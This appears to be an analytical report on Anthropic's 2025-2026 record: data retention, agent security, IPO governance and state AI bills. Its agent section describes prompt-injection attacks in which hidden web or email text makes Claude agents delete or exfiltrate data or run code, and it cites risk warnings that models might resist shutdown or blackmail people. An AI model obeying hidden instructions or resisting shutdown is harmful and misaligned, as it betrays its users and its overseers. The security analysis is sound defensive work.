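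Customers objected to the data retention rule. Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* relays a report that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the model while its lawyers examined the rule. Anthropic acknowledged in a report that customers used to having nothing stored would dislike the rule, and that it carried "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not, and in August announced its own zero-retention offer, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. thezvi reports that the S-1 also discusses the problem, and counts it among the reasons for Anthropic's weaker third quarter.

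On 1 September Anthropic announced a replacement it had developed with more than 100 customers. It began rolling out an early version on 23 November, four days after its shares started trading. Metz explains in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers must still keep 30 days of data but can store it on their own cloud services and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data for signs of attack. If it finds any, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but only the customer can read the conversations.

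This looks like a good compromise, though it leaves a customer under suspicion to investigate itself. The transition is harder to defend. According to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*, the company let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without having their data retained until the new system reached them. In June Anthropic had argued that it needed stored data to detect certain attacks, and from September it did without that data for some customers. It may have chosen customers it considered low-risk, but it was also losing business.

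The June rule is still decent evidence that Anthropic will accept a commercial cost for safety, at least for a few months. It also weakens the safety argument for the consumer terms, because it shows the company can keep conversations for 30 days and look for misuse across many of them without training on any.

Anthropic treated businesses and consumers very differently. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* says an executive told CNBC that when businesses complained, Anthropic spent hundreds of hours working with them on an alternative. Consumers got a few more days to decide. A bank can take a large contract to OpenAI, but a single subscriber has little bargaining power, even though Anthropic tells investors that individual users help bring Claude into their workplaces.

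### Whether the brand promised privacy

The consumer terms are poor evidence that Anthropic neglects catastrophic risk, because protecting privacy and preventing catastrophe are different goals. A model that repeated something a user had confided might seriously harm that person, but the Responsible Scaling Policy concerns events that kill thousands. Anthropic could train on every conversation it receives and still be excellent at preventing biological attacks. The two goals can also conflict, as they did when Anthropic reduced its business customers' privacy to look for cyberattacks.

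But Anthropic did make privacy part of its safety brand. It announced its rule on training under a heading that joined safety and privacy, and included the rule in its reply to a government asking about AI safety. The phrase "constitutional principles" could mislead people about what it covered, since the privacy principles that Anthropic quotes from Claude's constitution concern the model's answers. One is to choose the response "most respectful of everyone's privacy", which a model can do even if its developer trains on users' chats.

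Anthropic revised its promise openly. It published the change, emailed users about it, and excluded old chats that users did not resume. The company's 2024 statement described its practice at the time and did not guarantee that the practice would never change.

Whether Anthropic still trains only with "explicit permission", its phrase from 2024, depends on how each user agreed. A user who read the small print and left the training setting on arguably gave explicit permission, but one who clicked "Accept" to get back to a half-finished conversation did not in any ordinary sense. Anthropic's records would show the same setting for both.

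## Releasing agents with known, unsolved security weaknesses

The consumer terms cover what people type to Claude. Anthropic's agents, which use tools to act for a person, can reach much more, including email, files and websites where the person is already logged in. Anthropic has released agents since October 2024, usually with a warning that outsiders might take control of them through prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material an agent reads make it act against its user's wishes. Neither Anthropic nor any rival has a complete defence, so Anthropic, as a company known for safety, has to explain why it sells agents without one and whether a warning is enough.

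### Why hidden instructions work

Suppose a user asks Claude to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes. The page's owner has added an instruction for AI systems to recommend a certain brand of compost, written in white text on a white background. Claude can read the instruction even though the user can't see it. If Claude praises the compost in its summary, the owner's prompt injection has worked.

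The prompt injection does little harm here because Claude is only writing a summary. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes a more serious case, in which an agent reads a person's email to draft replies. One message contains hidden instructions to forward confidential emails to a stranger, and the agent could follow them while the user waits for the drafts.

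The problem is hard to fix because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The user's request and the contents of the web page both arrive as text, and the model has to work out which words to obey. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* says that AI "cannot distinguish between prompts and data". Database designers solved a similar problem by letting programs send commands and data separately. Separating them is harder for an agent because people often want it to follow instructions it finds. If a user asks Claude to do what their accountant's email says, the email is both data and a legitimate instruction.

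Developers can therefore make attacks less likely to succeed, but can't rule them out. They train models to recognise suspicious instructions, scan incoming text, limit what an agent may do and ask the user before risky steps. The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks that prompt injection can't be prevented in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) suggested that a differently designed model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. That may be right, but it would not help people who use today's agents.

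### Computer use and the browser pilot

In October 2024 Anthropic let developers try "computer use", which allowed Claude to look at screenshots, move a cursor, click and type. The announcement, *Developing a computer use model*, raised concerns about prompt injection and told users to take precautions. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use (beta)*, warned more bluntly that Claude would sometimes follow commands it found in content "even if it conflicts with the user's instructions", and asked developers to inform their users and get their consent. The model's documentation, quoted by Willison (2024), recommended running Claude on a separate virtual machine, limiting its access to sensitive data and keeping a person involved in sensitive tasks.

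Within days the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could get Claude to download and run a malicious program. In *ZombAIs*, Willison (2024) called the attack "pretty much the simplest thing that can possibly work".

Anthropic argued that it was better to introduce computer use while its models still needed only ASL-2 safeguards, so that it could start dealing with problems "before the stakes are too high". This was a good argument at the time, because Claude was not yet useful enough for many people to rely on. It scored 14.9% on a test of operating a computer, on which people generally score 70–75%. But the argument gets weaker with each launch, and by May 2025 Anthropic was releasing models with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic also wasn't catching up with a competitor when it introduced computer use, since the next-best system scored 7.7% on the same test.

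Anthropic was more cautious with Claude for Chrome, a browser extension it began testing in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to its expensive Max plan. It also published attack success rates, in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. The company ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, with Claude in an "autonomous mode" that skipped most requests for approval. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack before the safeguards were added, an email posing as a security notice got Claude to delete the user's messages without asking. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

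The extension asked for approval before purchases and other high-risk actions, and Anthropic blocked it from financial sites. The company also advised testers not to use it on sites with legal, medical or other sensitive information. Anthropic wanted to get the attack rates "much closer to zero" before releasing the extension more widely.

Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and struggled to see how releasing such agents could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. He acknowledged that Anthropic did not recommend autonomous mode. The 11.2% is the share of deliberate attacks that succeeded, not the share of all browsing sessions that would go wrong. But his main point is fair, because a safeguard that fails against one attack in nine is too weak to rely on.

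In November 2025 Anthropic opened its browser extension to all Max subscribers, citing an attack success rate of about 1% for its new model, Claude Opus 4.5. It said that this rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent was immune to attacks.

### Cowork's known flaw

In January 2026, Anthropic launched Cowork, an agent for people who don't write code. Users could give it access to folders on their computer and ask it to sort files or write reports. According to Willison (2026), it was at first open only to Max subscribers, who pay $100 or $200 a month. This restriction limited the number of users, but it did not select for people who understood the risks.

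Anthropic warned in its announcement, quoted by SmarterX, that Claude could take "potentially destructive actions such as deleting local files" if instructed to. Fortune (2026) reported that the company acknowledged prompt injection could still get past its defences. Anthropic advised people to limit Claude to trusted sites and be careful with sensitive files. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) described this advice as leaving much of the responsibility to users.

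Two days after the launch, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated that hidden instructions in a document could make Cowork send a user's files to an attacker without anyone's approval. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* attributed the attack to "known-but-unresolved isolation flaws" in the environment where Claude runs code. According to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*, Rehberger had already reported the weakness in Claude's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but allegedly not fixed it. The attack also worked on Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had praised for its resistance to such attacks less than two months earlier.

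Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict access to files (Apostol, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*). PromptArmor demonstrated the theft on its own test files, and it had an interest in publicity because it sells security services. Even so, this is the worst of Anthropic's agent launches. Nobody knows how to stop every prompt injection, but engineers can restrict where an agent can send files, and Anthropic began doing so once the demonstration was public. Its general warning also didn't tell users that Cowork had a specific flaw that someone had already reported. The Decoder notes that Claude Code wrote Cowork in a week and a half, which suggests that Anthropic could have taken some time to fix the flaw before launch.

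### Agents that no longer ask

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic released the browser extension to customers on every paid plan. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Claude now approved its own actions by default, after a separate classifier checked that each one was safe and matched the user's request. Users could switch this off. A year earlier, Anthropic had called autonomous operation experimental. In mid-August, Anthropic made a similar "auto mode" the default in Claude Code.

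There is a good safety argument for asking users for approval less often. A person who has approved 60 harmless actions in an hour will probably approve the next one without reading it. Anthropic has called this "approval fatigue" and described it as a serious issue. A classifier doesn't get tired, so it may catch attacks that a bored user would approve. But the change also makes the product more convenient, and its safety depends on how well the classifier handles attacks its developers have not seen.

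Evidence conflicts on how well Opus 5 resists attacks in auto mode. Boris Cherny of Anthropic cited a test that the company had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None succeeded, and Cherny suggested that layered defences could reduce the success of unseen attacks to about zero. Rehberger then built an attack that starts from a request to summarise a website. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, which he published as wunderwuzzi (2026), reports that the attack let him run his code on a user's machine in 60–80% of a small number of attempts.

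Both results can be correct. By a common rule of thumb, an event that never happens in n independent trials probably has a true rate below 3/n. For the 720 runs, that limit is about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are likely to turn out alike, and if only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the limit is about 4%. Neither figure applies to an attack unlike the ones tested, and a determined attacker will look for one. Rehberger's result therefore refutes any general claim that unseen attacks hardly ever work, though it doesn't show that auto mode usually fails.

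*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed. He advises people to run the agent in an isolated environment and monitor it, whatever mode they use. That is sound advice for a professional programmer, but many people who accept a default setting will never see it.

Outsiders have also found ordinary software bugs. In July, Manifold Security reported that any other extension in a user's browser could make Claude for Chrome read their email, documents and calendar. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Manifold considered the flaw more serious when users had let Claude act without asking. In October, Noma Labs described a flaw in Claude Code's desktop app that could expose programmers' passwords and keys. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* reports that Anthropic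 rated this flaw 8.7 out of 10 for severity and fixed it, after the researchers had found a way around its first repair. Cybernews also mentions a researcher who accused Anthropic of fixing two other flaws without properly informing users. If the accusation is true, it damages Anthropic's record of openness, because users who never hear about a flaw have no reason to check whether anyone exploited it.

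Anthropic went back to a small release and more user approvals with Claude Duet, a personal agent that monitors a user's connected apps and works while they are away. Anthropic opened a waitlist for subscribers in the United States on 21 October 2026 (*Introducing Claude Duet*, 2026). Duet must ask before it makes payments, deletes information or sends sensitive messages. It may not trade securities or move money between bank accounts even if the user approves, and it never sees the user's passwords.

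An outside firm tested Duet with access to its source code. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) reports that further testing of Duet's browser and sign-in form was still under way after launch. Anthropic acknowledged that the checks on outgoing messages might miss sensitive information. The article gives no attack success rate for Duet, so it is hard to compare Duet with the browser extension.

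On 23 November Anthropic launched Claude Ship for teams of programmers. According to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تُشعل سباق البرمجة الذكية اليوم* (2026), one feature, still in preview, can automatically approve routine code changes that meet a team's written rules and send sensitive ones to a person. Cybernews reports that researchers had already tricked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft by hiding instructions in proposed code changes. Claude Ship will also read proposed code changes, though this doesn't prove that it is vulnerable.

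### What the attack rates measure

Anthropic now publishes attack success rates by product, number of attempts and safeguards used. VentureBeat contrasts this with years in which nobody quantified the risk. The table shows some of the main results. Red-teamers are people who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

| Model and setting | Attacks | Success without added safeguards | Success with them |
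|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome pilot, August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Opus 4.5 in Chrome, November 2025 | Automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6 controlling a screen, February 2026 | One attempt, then up to 200 | 17.8%, rising to 78.6% | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
| Opus 4.5 in Chrome, retested in summer 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional red-teamers | 17.6% | 16.7% with the safeguards of November 2025 |
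| Opus 5 in Chrome, summer 2026 | The same stronger attacks | 3.8% | 0% with the newest safeguards |

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its improved safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. When the company later tried stronger attacks, the best safeguards from November reduced the rate only from 17.6% to 16.7%. Anthropic had also changed other parts of its testing, so the comparison is not exact. But it suggests that the "1%" Anthropic gave customers applied to attacks it already knew about, and that a skilled attacker might have succeeded more than ten times as often. The same caution applies to the rate of less than 0.08% that Anthropic gives for Opus 4.8 on a help page, since that test also combined known techniques.

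Anthropic retired the older browser test because the newest models stopped every attack in it. This was reasonable, since a test that every model passes can't measure further progress. But a chart of falling percentages from 2025 to 2026 would now mix results from easy and hard tests. Comparisons on a single test are more trustworthy, and they show large improvements. Without added safeguards, Opus 5 resisted the professional red-teamers' attacks far better than Opus 4.5 did.

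Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent. According to The Decoder, the security firm Gray Swan found that a single strong attack got through Opus 4.5's defences 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, 100 attempts would give an attacker a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Gray Swan measured 63%, which matches the figure in the previous paragraph only by coincidence. Some attacks work nearly every time and others almost never do, so repeating a bad one achieves little. For example, if one scenario in 100 always worked and the rest never did, the average success rate would be 1%, but an attacker stuck with one of the other 99 would never succeed, however many times they tried.

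An attacker who learns from failures can do better than one who simply keeps trying, and can then use one successful attack on everyone who runs the same product. Users' risks are therefore linked, which an average rate doesn't show.

The rates also don't measure how often Claude encounters attacks. Suppose that one web page in 10,000 contains an attack and an agent reads 100 pages a day. It would encounter three or four attacks a year. At a 1% success rate, the user would have a nearly 4% chance of suffering a successful attack that year, and at 11.2% the chance would be about one in three. With a million such users, even the lower rate would produce more than 35,000 victims a year. The attack frequency in this example is invented, and the true frequency matters as much as any rate in the table.

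### Comparison with rival agents

Perplexity, Google and Microsoft had already announced browser assistants when Anthropic began its browser pilot with 1,000 people, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Anthropic wrote that it saw browser-using AI as "inevitable" and that the emergence of other agents made its safety work especially urgent. As with Gulf funding and the scaling policy, it treated what others were doing as a reason to take part, but this time it started on a smaller scale and published its failures.

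Anthropic's models also do better than competitors' on outside benchmarks. In a later Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier quotes these figures from Anthropic's documentation, but Gray Swan designed the benchmark. Customers who would otherwise have bought GPT-5.6 Sol benefit from using a model that attackers hijacked a tenth as often in this test.

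Duet also looks cautious compared with Meta's Muse agent. Muse drew millions of downloads, according to The Standard's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*. The New Republic relays a report that Muse accepted a low offer for something its user was selling and gave the buyer the user's home address without telling the user. Duet has a waitlist and stricter limits, but The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet* says it is also less capable of personal tasks such as booking reservations. Some of Duet's apparent caution may therefore be due to tasks it can't yet do well.

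Anthropic was more careful than its main rivals with browser and personal agents. That claim is weaker for computer use, which it released before they did, and for Cowork.

### Who bears the risk

Anthropic's best argument for releasing unfinished agents is that "internal testing can't replicate" how people browse, what they ask for and how malicious content appears. The company adds successful attacks, including some from real-world monitoring, to a library it uses to train later models. The improvement between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 suggests this works. But many of the worst flaws were found by outside researchers, who could have looked for them before launch, on test accounts with no real data. The Cowork case shows that finding a flaw early doesn't protect users unless the company acts on it.

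The argument against releasing these agents is that warnings pass the risk to users who can't judge it. The Decoder observes that people can learn to spot phishing emails, but ordinary users can't defend themselves against text they can't see. Limiting Claude to trusted sites doesn't help much, because even a trusted inbox contains messages from strangers. Anthropic told its first testers to avoid sites with financial, legal and medical information, but most people's email contains all three. In a survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, quoted by TechRadar, 36% of consumers said they had given an agent access to their email, and 20% to their financial accounts.

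A user's consent also doesn't cover everyone the agent can harm. If a user lets Claude manage her inbox and an attacker steals its contents, the attacker gets messages that her sister and her lawyer sent in confidence. Neither the sister nor the lawyer saw a warning or had a chance to refuse.

Disclosure helps large customers more than individual users. A bank's security team can read that attacks on Opus 4.6 failed in a coding environment but often succeeded when the model controlled a screen, and can allow coding and forbid screen control. A person who installs a browser extension is unlikely to read Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, and would have to trust tests that the company mostly ran itself.

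Anthropic has a fairly good record here if judged by what it has said. It never promised that its agents would be secure. It said it wanted attack rates much closer to zero before releasing the browser extension widely, and on its own tests it achieved that. Its documents have also become more specific. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company tells investors that models may act against a user's intent. Anthropic has also disclosed accidents that involved no hidden instructions from an attacker. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes tests in which Claude models broke into three organisations' systems.

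But these disclosures do not reduce the danger for most users. Hard limits protect people whether or not they read the disclosures. If a hidden instruction gets past all of Duet's filters, the rule against bank transfers should still prevent it from emptying the user's account. Anthropic could apply more such limits to its widely available agents, for example by requiring a person's approval whenever an agent sends private data to a new recipient. That would make the agents slower and less pleasant to use, and in the summer of 2026 Anthropic instead chose to let them approve more of their own actions.

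## The public offering and who can hold the company to its mission

Anthropic warns its investors as well as its users. Before it could sell shares to the public, it had to describe in a legal filing how it might fail and who would control it after the offering. Public shareholders normally gain some say over a company when it lists, but Anthropic arranged its offering to give them very little, so that their demands would not threaten its mission. It therefore matters who holds the power instead, and what anyone else could do if those people abandoned the mission.

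### A record sale and a quick fall

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. It sold about 956 million new shares for $79.4 billion. According to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026), existing shareholders sold another 23 million, bringing the total to $81.3 billion. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) also counts a $26 billion private placement at the same price, for a total of $107.3 billion. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reports that the public offering grew to $93.5 billion after the banks managing the sale used an option to buy extra shares.

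Reports of the company's value differ for a similar reason. Some include only existing shares, while "fully diluted" figures also include shares that employees may receive later. An asterisk in the table marks a value estimated from the share price.

| Date | Share price | Fully diluted value | Existing shares only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, pricing | $83 | $1.5 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
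| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | Briefly above $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion* |
| 19 November, close | About $97 | $1.75 trillion | $1.3 trillion* |
| 20 November, during trading | $88.25 | $1.6 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 24 November, lowest point | $75.61 | $1.4 trillion* | Just under $1 trillion |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $1.5 trillion* | $1.1 trillion* |

The prices for 24 November come from *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026). Technology shares fell generally that week, so the drop is poor evidence of what investors thought about Anthropic's mission. Many of its future shareholders may not think about the mission at all. Cyprus Mail cites an estimate that index funds, which buy whatever is in a stock index, could buy up to 30% of the shares by the end of the year.

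### What Anthropic told investors about its purpose

In its prospectus, Anthropic uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times for its aim of developing advanced AI for humanity's benefit. It also writes, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*.

Anthropic devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risks. SpaceX's filing had 38 pages on risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Besides the "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Anthropic warned that models might resist being shut down, or blackmail people to avoid it. If models help build their successors, they might pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". New models might also arrive faster than Anthropic can test and safeguard them.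 Anthropic added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic accident, according to CBS News.

David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to pay for a race toward more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outrun safety. Anthropic does admit this, but the admission is weak evidence of candor. A company going public has a strong legal reason to list every danger it can think of, because investors who lose money will then find it harder to claim that nobody warned them.

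thezvi, who read the filing closely, thinks that Anthropic understated the danger. In his view it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated the problem of controlling AI as a fairly ordinary one, so that it could claim a grand mission and still sound like a normal company. He also reads it as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. Several of the warnings support him. Anthropic writes, for example, that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", and gives the consequence as harm to its business. That is what a prospectus is for, but it is a strange way to describe something that might kill the investors.

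NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic told investors its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this hurts shareholders in the near term. This is one of the less dramatic warnings, but it may do more for safety than the rest, because Anthropic can point to it if it holds back a model and the share price falls.

### Five classes of share

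Anthropic has five classes of share, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Who holds it | What it decides | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of votes on general matters, at one vote per share | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
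| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few specified matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The founders decide together how to vote their Class F share. If most of them can't agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Selling more shares to the public doesn't reduce the 50.1%. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share disappears after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the Los Angeles Times puts the delay at about three years. Once the share disappears, the directors would serve staggered three-year terms, so outsiders could not replace the whole board at once. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that large American companies have mostly given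 up staggered terms because they make companies less responsive to shareholders.

Founder control by itself is weak evidence of a mission. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in much the same way, and few people would consider that a safety measure. Anthropic's structure is unusual because of the Trust.

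### How strong the Trust is

Four people serve on the five-seat Trust: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees choose their own successors. None of the four became known through work on AI safety, which supports thezvi's description of the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They can take expert advice, but they would have to judge whether Anthropic's own experts are wrong about a model that few outsiders have studied.

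Anthropic gives the Trust no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees mostly work through the directors they choose, although they must also approve some Risk Reports under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The Trust's right to choose most of the directors also does not guarantee it a majority at any given meeting. On 7 October 2026, before the listing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described a board with seven seats, four of them for the Trust to fill. One of those four was vacant, so the board had three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, who were the two Amodeis and one director elected by investors. The chief executive could break a tie, so Dario Amodei could have outvoted the Trust's directors if the other two had voted with him. loops expected Anthropic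 to change its charter again before the listing, so the tie-breaking rule may no longer apply. But the example shows why it matters whether the Trust fills its seats promptly.

Anthropic also made it possible to overrule the Trust. In 2023 it said that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. loops found no such mechanism in the company's charter before the listing and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. After reading the S-1, thezvi concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E votes presumably count toward this, since they apply only to special matters. thezvi says Anthropic allots these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity.

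An override has good reason to exist, because without one nobody else could remove the five trustees, who choose their own successors, if they became incompetent or fell under someone's influence. But employees are a doubtful check on the founders, because they chose to work for them and many own shares in the company. How well the Trust is protected depends on how many employees must agree to an override.

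### A dispute over one release

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model, and the Trust and the directors it chose want three more months of tests. Investors holding 80% of the Class A votes want the model released at once and propose a resolution to that effect.

The investors have about 40% of the total vote, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9%. Their resolution therefore fails if the founders oppose it. With the founders' support it gets 90%, but the board can still decline to release the model, because under Delaware law the board manages the company. The investors also can't remove the directors whom the Trust chose. They can sell their shares, or perhaps sue.

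Now suppose the Trust's directors are content to release the model and the same investors want to wait because they think it is dangerous. The investors lose in the same way, because the structure that stops shareholders from hurrying Anthropic would also stop them from slowing it down.

In a third case, the founders want to release the model and the Trust objects. The Trust cannot order Amodei to stop, but its directors can, and they can dismiss him if he refuses. If those directors side with the founders, the Trust can replace them, but that would take time, and a release can be completed in a day. The founders could also ask the employees to help them overrule the Trust. The Los Angeles Times calls this kind of conflict one of the murkier parts of the arrangement.

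OpenAI's history suggests how an attempt to hold Anthropic to its mission might go. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss Sam Altman, then took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they also have formal votes.

### What Delaware law adds

Delaware law requires Anthropic's directors to balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its public purpose. The directors must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how the company has promoted that purpose.

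The duty to balance is easy to meet. Directors who are informed and have no personal stake in a decision satisfy it unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the decision. A board that read a serious safety report and discussed what competitors might do would probably meet the duty whether it then released a risky model or held it back for a year.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, those suing must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, owning $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%. The offering therefore made suing much easier. When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, 2% of it was worth about $19 billion. At the closing price on 24 November, $2 million bought about 24,400 shares, which a few former employees who kept their stock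 could easily own between them.

They would still have to win under that lenient standard, and investors who think Anthropic is too cautious can sue on the same terms. People who own no shares have no claim under this law, even if a model harms them, because directors owe them no duty based on the company's public benefit purpose. They might have other claims, such as for an injury, but only after the harm has happened.

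Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called Anthropic's legal status "a bigger deal" than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. It may matter more as a signal to investors that the company can put its purpose ahead of their returns, but it looks weaker as a means of enforcement. The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee OpenAI's foundation because it is a charity, and in 2025 they used that position to obtain conditions on the company's restructuring. No official has a comparable role at Anthropic.

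### The founders' answer

Anthropic defends this arrangement in its filing, quoted by KSL, by saying that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said that the company's stronger finances only strengthened its resolve to do the right thing, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. Anthropic declined to answer questions from the Los Angeles Times, citing the rules that restrict what companies say during an offering.

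Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the interests of the Trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. The Los Angeles Times columnist compares the Company Purpose with Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", which did not prevent federal privacy charges within a few years of Google's listing. He argues that putting good intentions in a document doesn't make them permanent, though he doesn't claim that Anthropic will repeat Google's conduct.

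The founders' best reply to the suspicion that greed drives their decisions is that each has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic equity. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, and would keep about $4 billion of that. The pledge weakens the suspicion because someone with $4 billion has little personal need for more.

The pledge doesn't make the founders indifferent to the share price. If the price doubles, so does the amount they can give away, and a founder who believes the donations will save lives may want that more than extra money to spend on themselves. The pledge is also voluntary, and it doesn't reduce the founders' control. Lichtenberg points out that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the Class F vote.

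The two Amodeis have sold little so far. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, each sold about 3.4 million shares, worth just over $280 million, to the underwriters the day after the debut. That was about 1.4% of Dario Amodei's holdings. Nairametrics' *Anthropic stock falls below $83 IPO price days after record debut* (2026) reports that he still holds 202.8 million shares and stock units directly and controls another 35.9 million in trusts.

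According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic has also given roughly 5% of itself, about 847 million Class N shares, to a Public Benefit Fund that it set up. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. The gift is firmer than a pledge because Anthropic has already set the shares aside. But it is evidence of generosity, not of caution, since a company could fund many hospitals and still release a model too early.

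### The California and New York bills

If shareholders can't hold Anthropic to its mission and the Trust might not, the remaining check is the law, which applies whatever the founders want. The Center for AI Safety's charge that Anthropic was working to weaken state AI bills therefore matters a great deal.

The best evidence for the charge concerns SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the rules even if nobody had yet been hurt.

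In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to the legislature that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted them to narrow the state's power to enforce the law against companies that had not yet caused harm, and to drop a proposed new state agency for frontier models. It argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so detailed rules might require the wrong ones. It said the state should instead make companies publish their safety plans and hold them liable if a catastrophe happened and the plan had been inadequate.

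Legislators accepted much of this in August. They dropped the agency and limited penalties to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Anthropic helped weaken SB 1047, but it did so in published letters and ended up more favourable to the bill than OpenAI, Google and Meta, which opposed it. The amendments may have improved the bill's chances, although it did not become law.

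Anthropic's argument about best practices was reasonable in 2024, when hardly any company had tested safeguards like its own. Its preference for liability after the fact is harder to accept from a company that worries about catastrophe. Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and a severe enough catastrophe might leave no one to bring a lawsuit. Anthropic has now told investors that no insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic accident, so the threat of liability would deter too little.

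California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed on 8 September, before the legislature's final vote. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Newsom signed it that month. Anthropic said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed on one.

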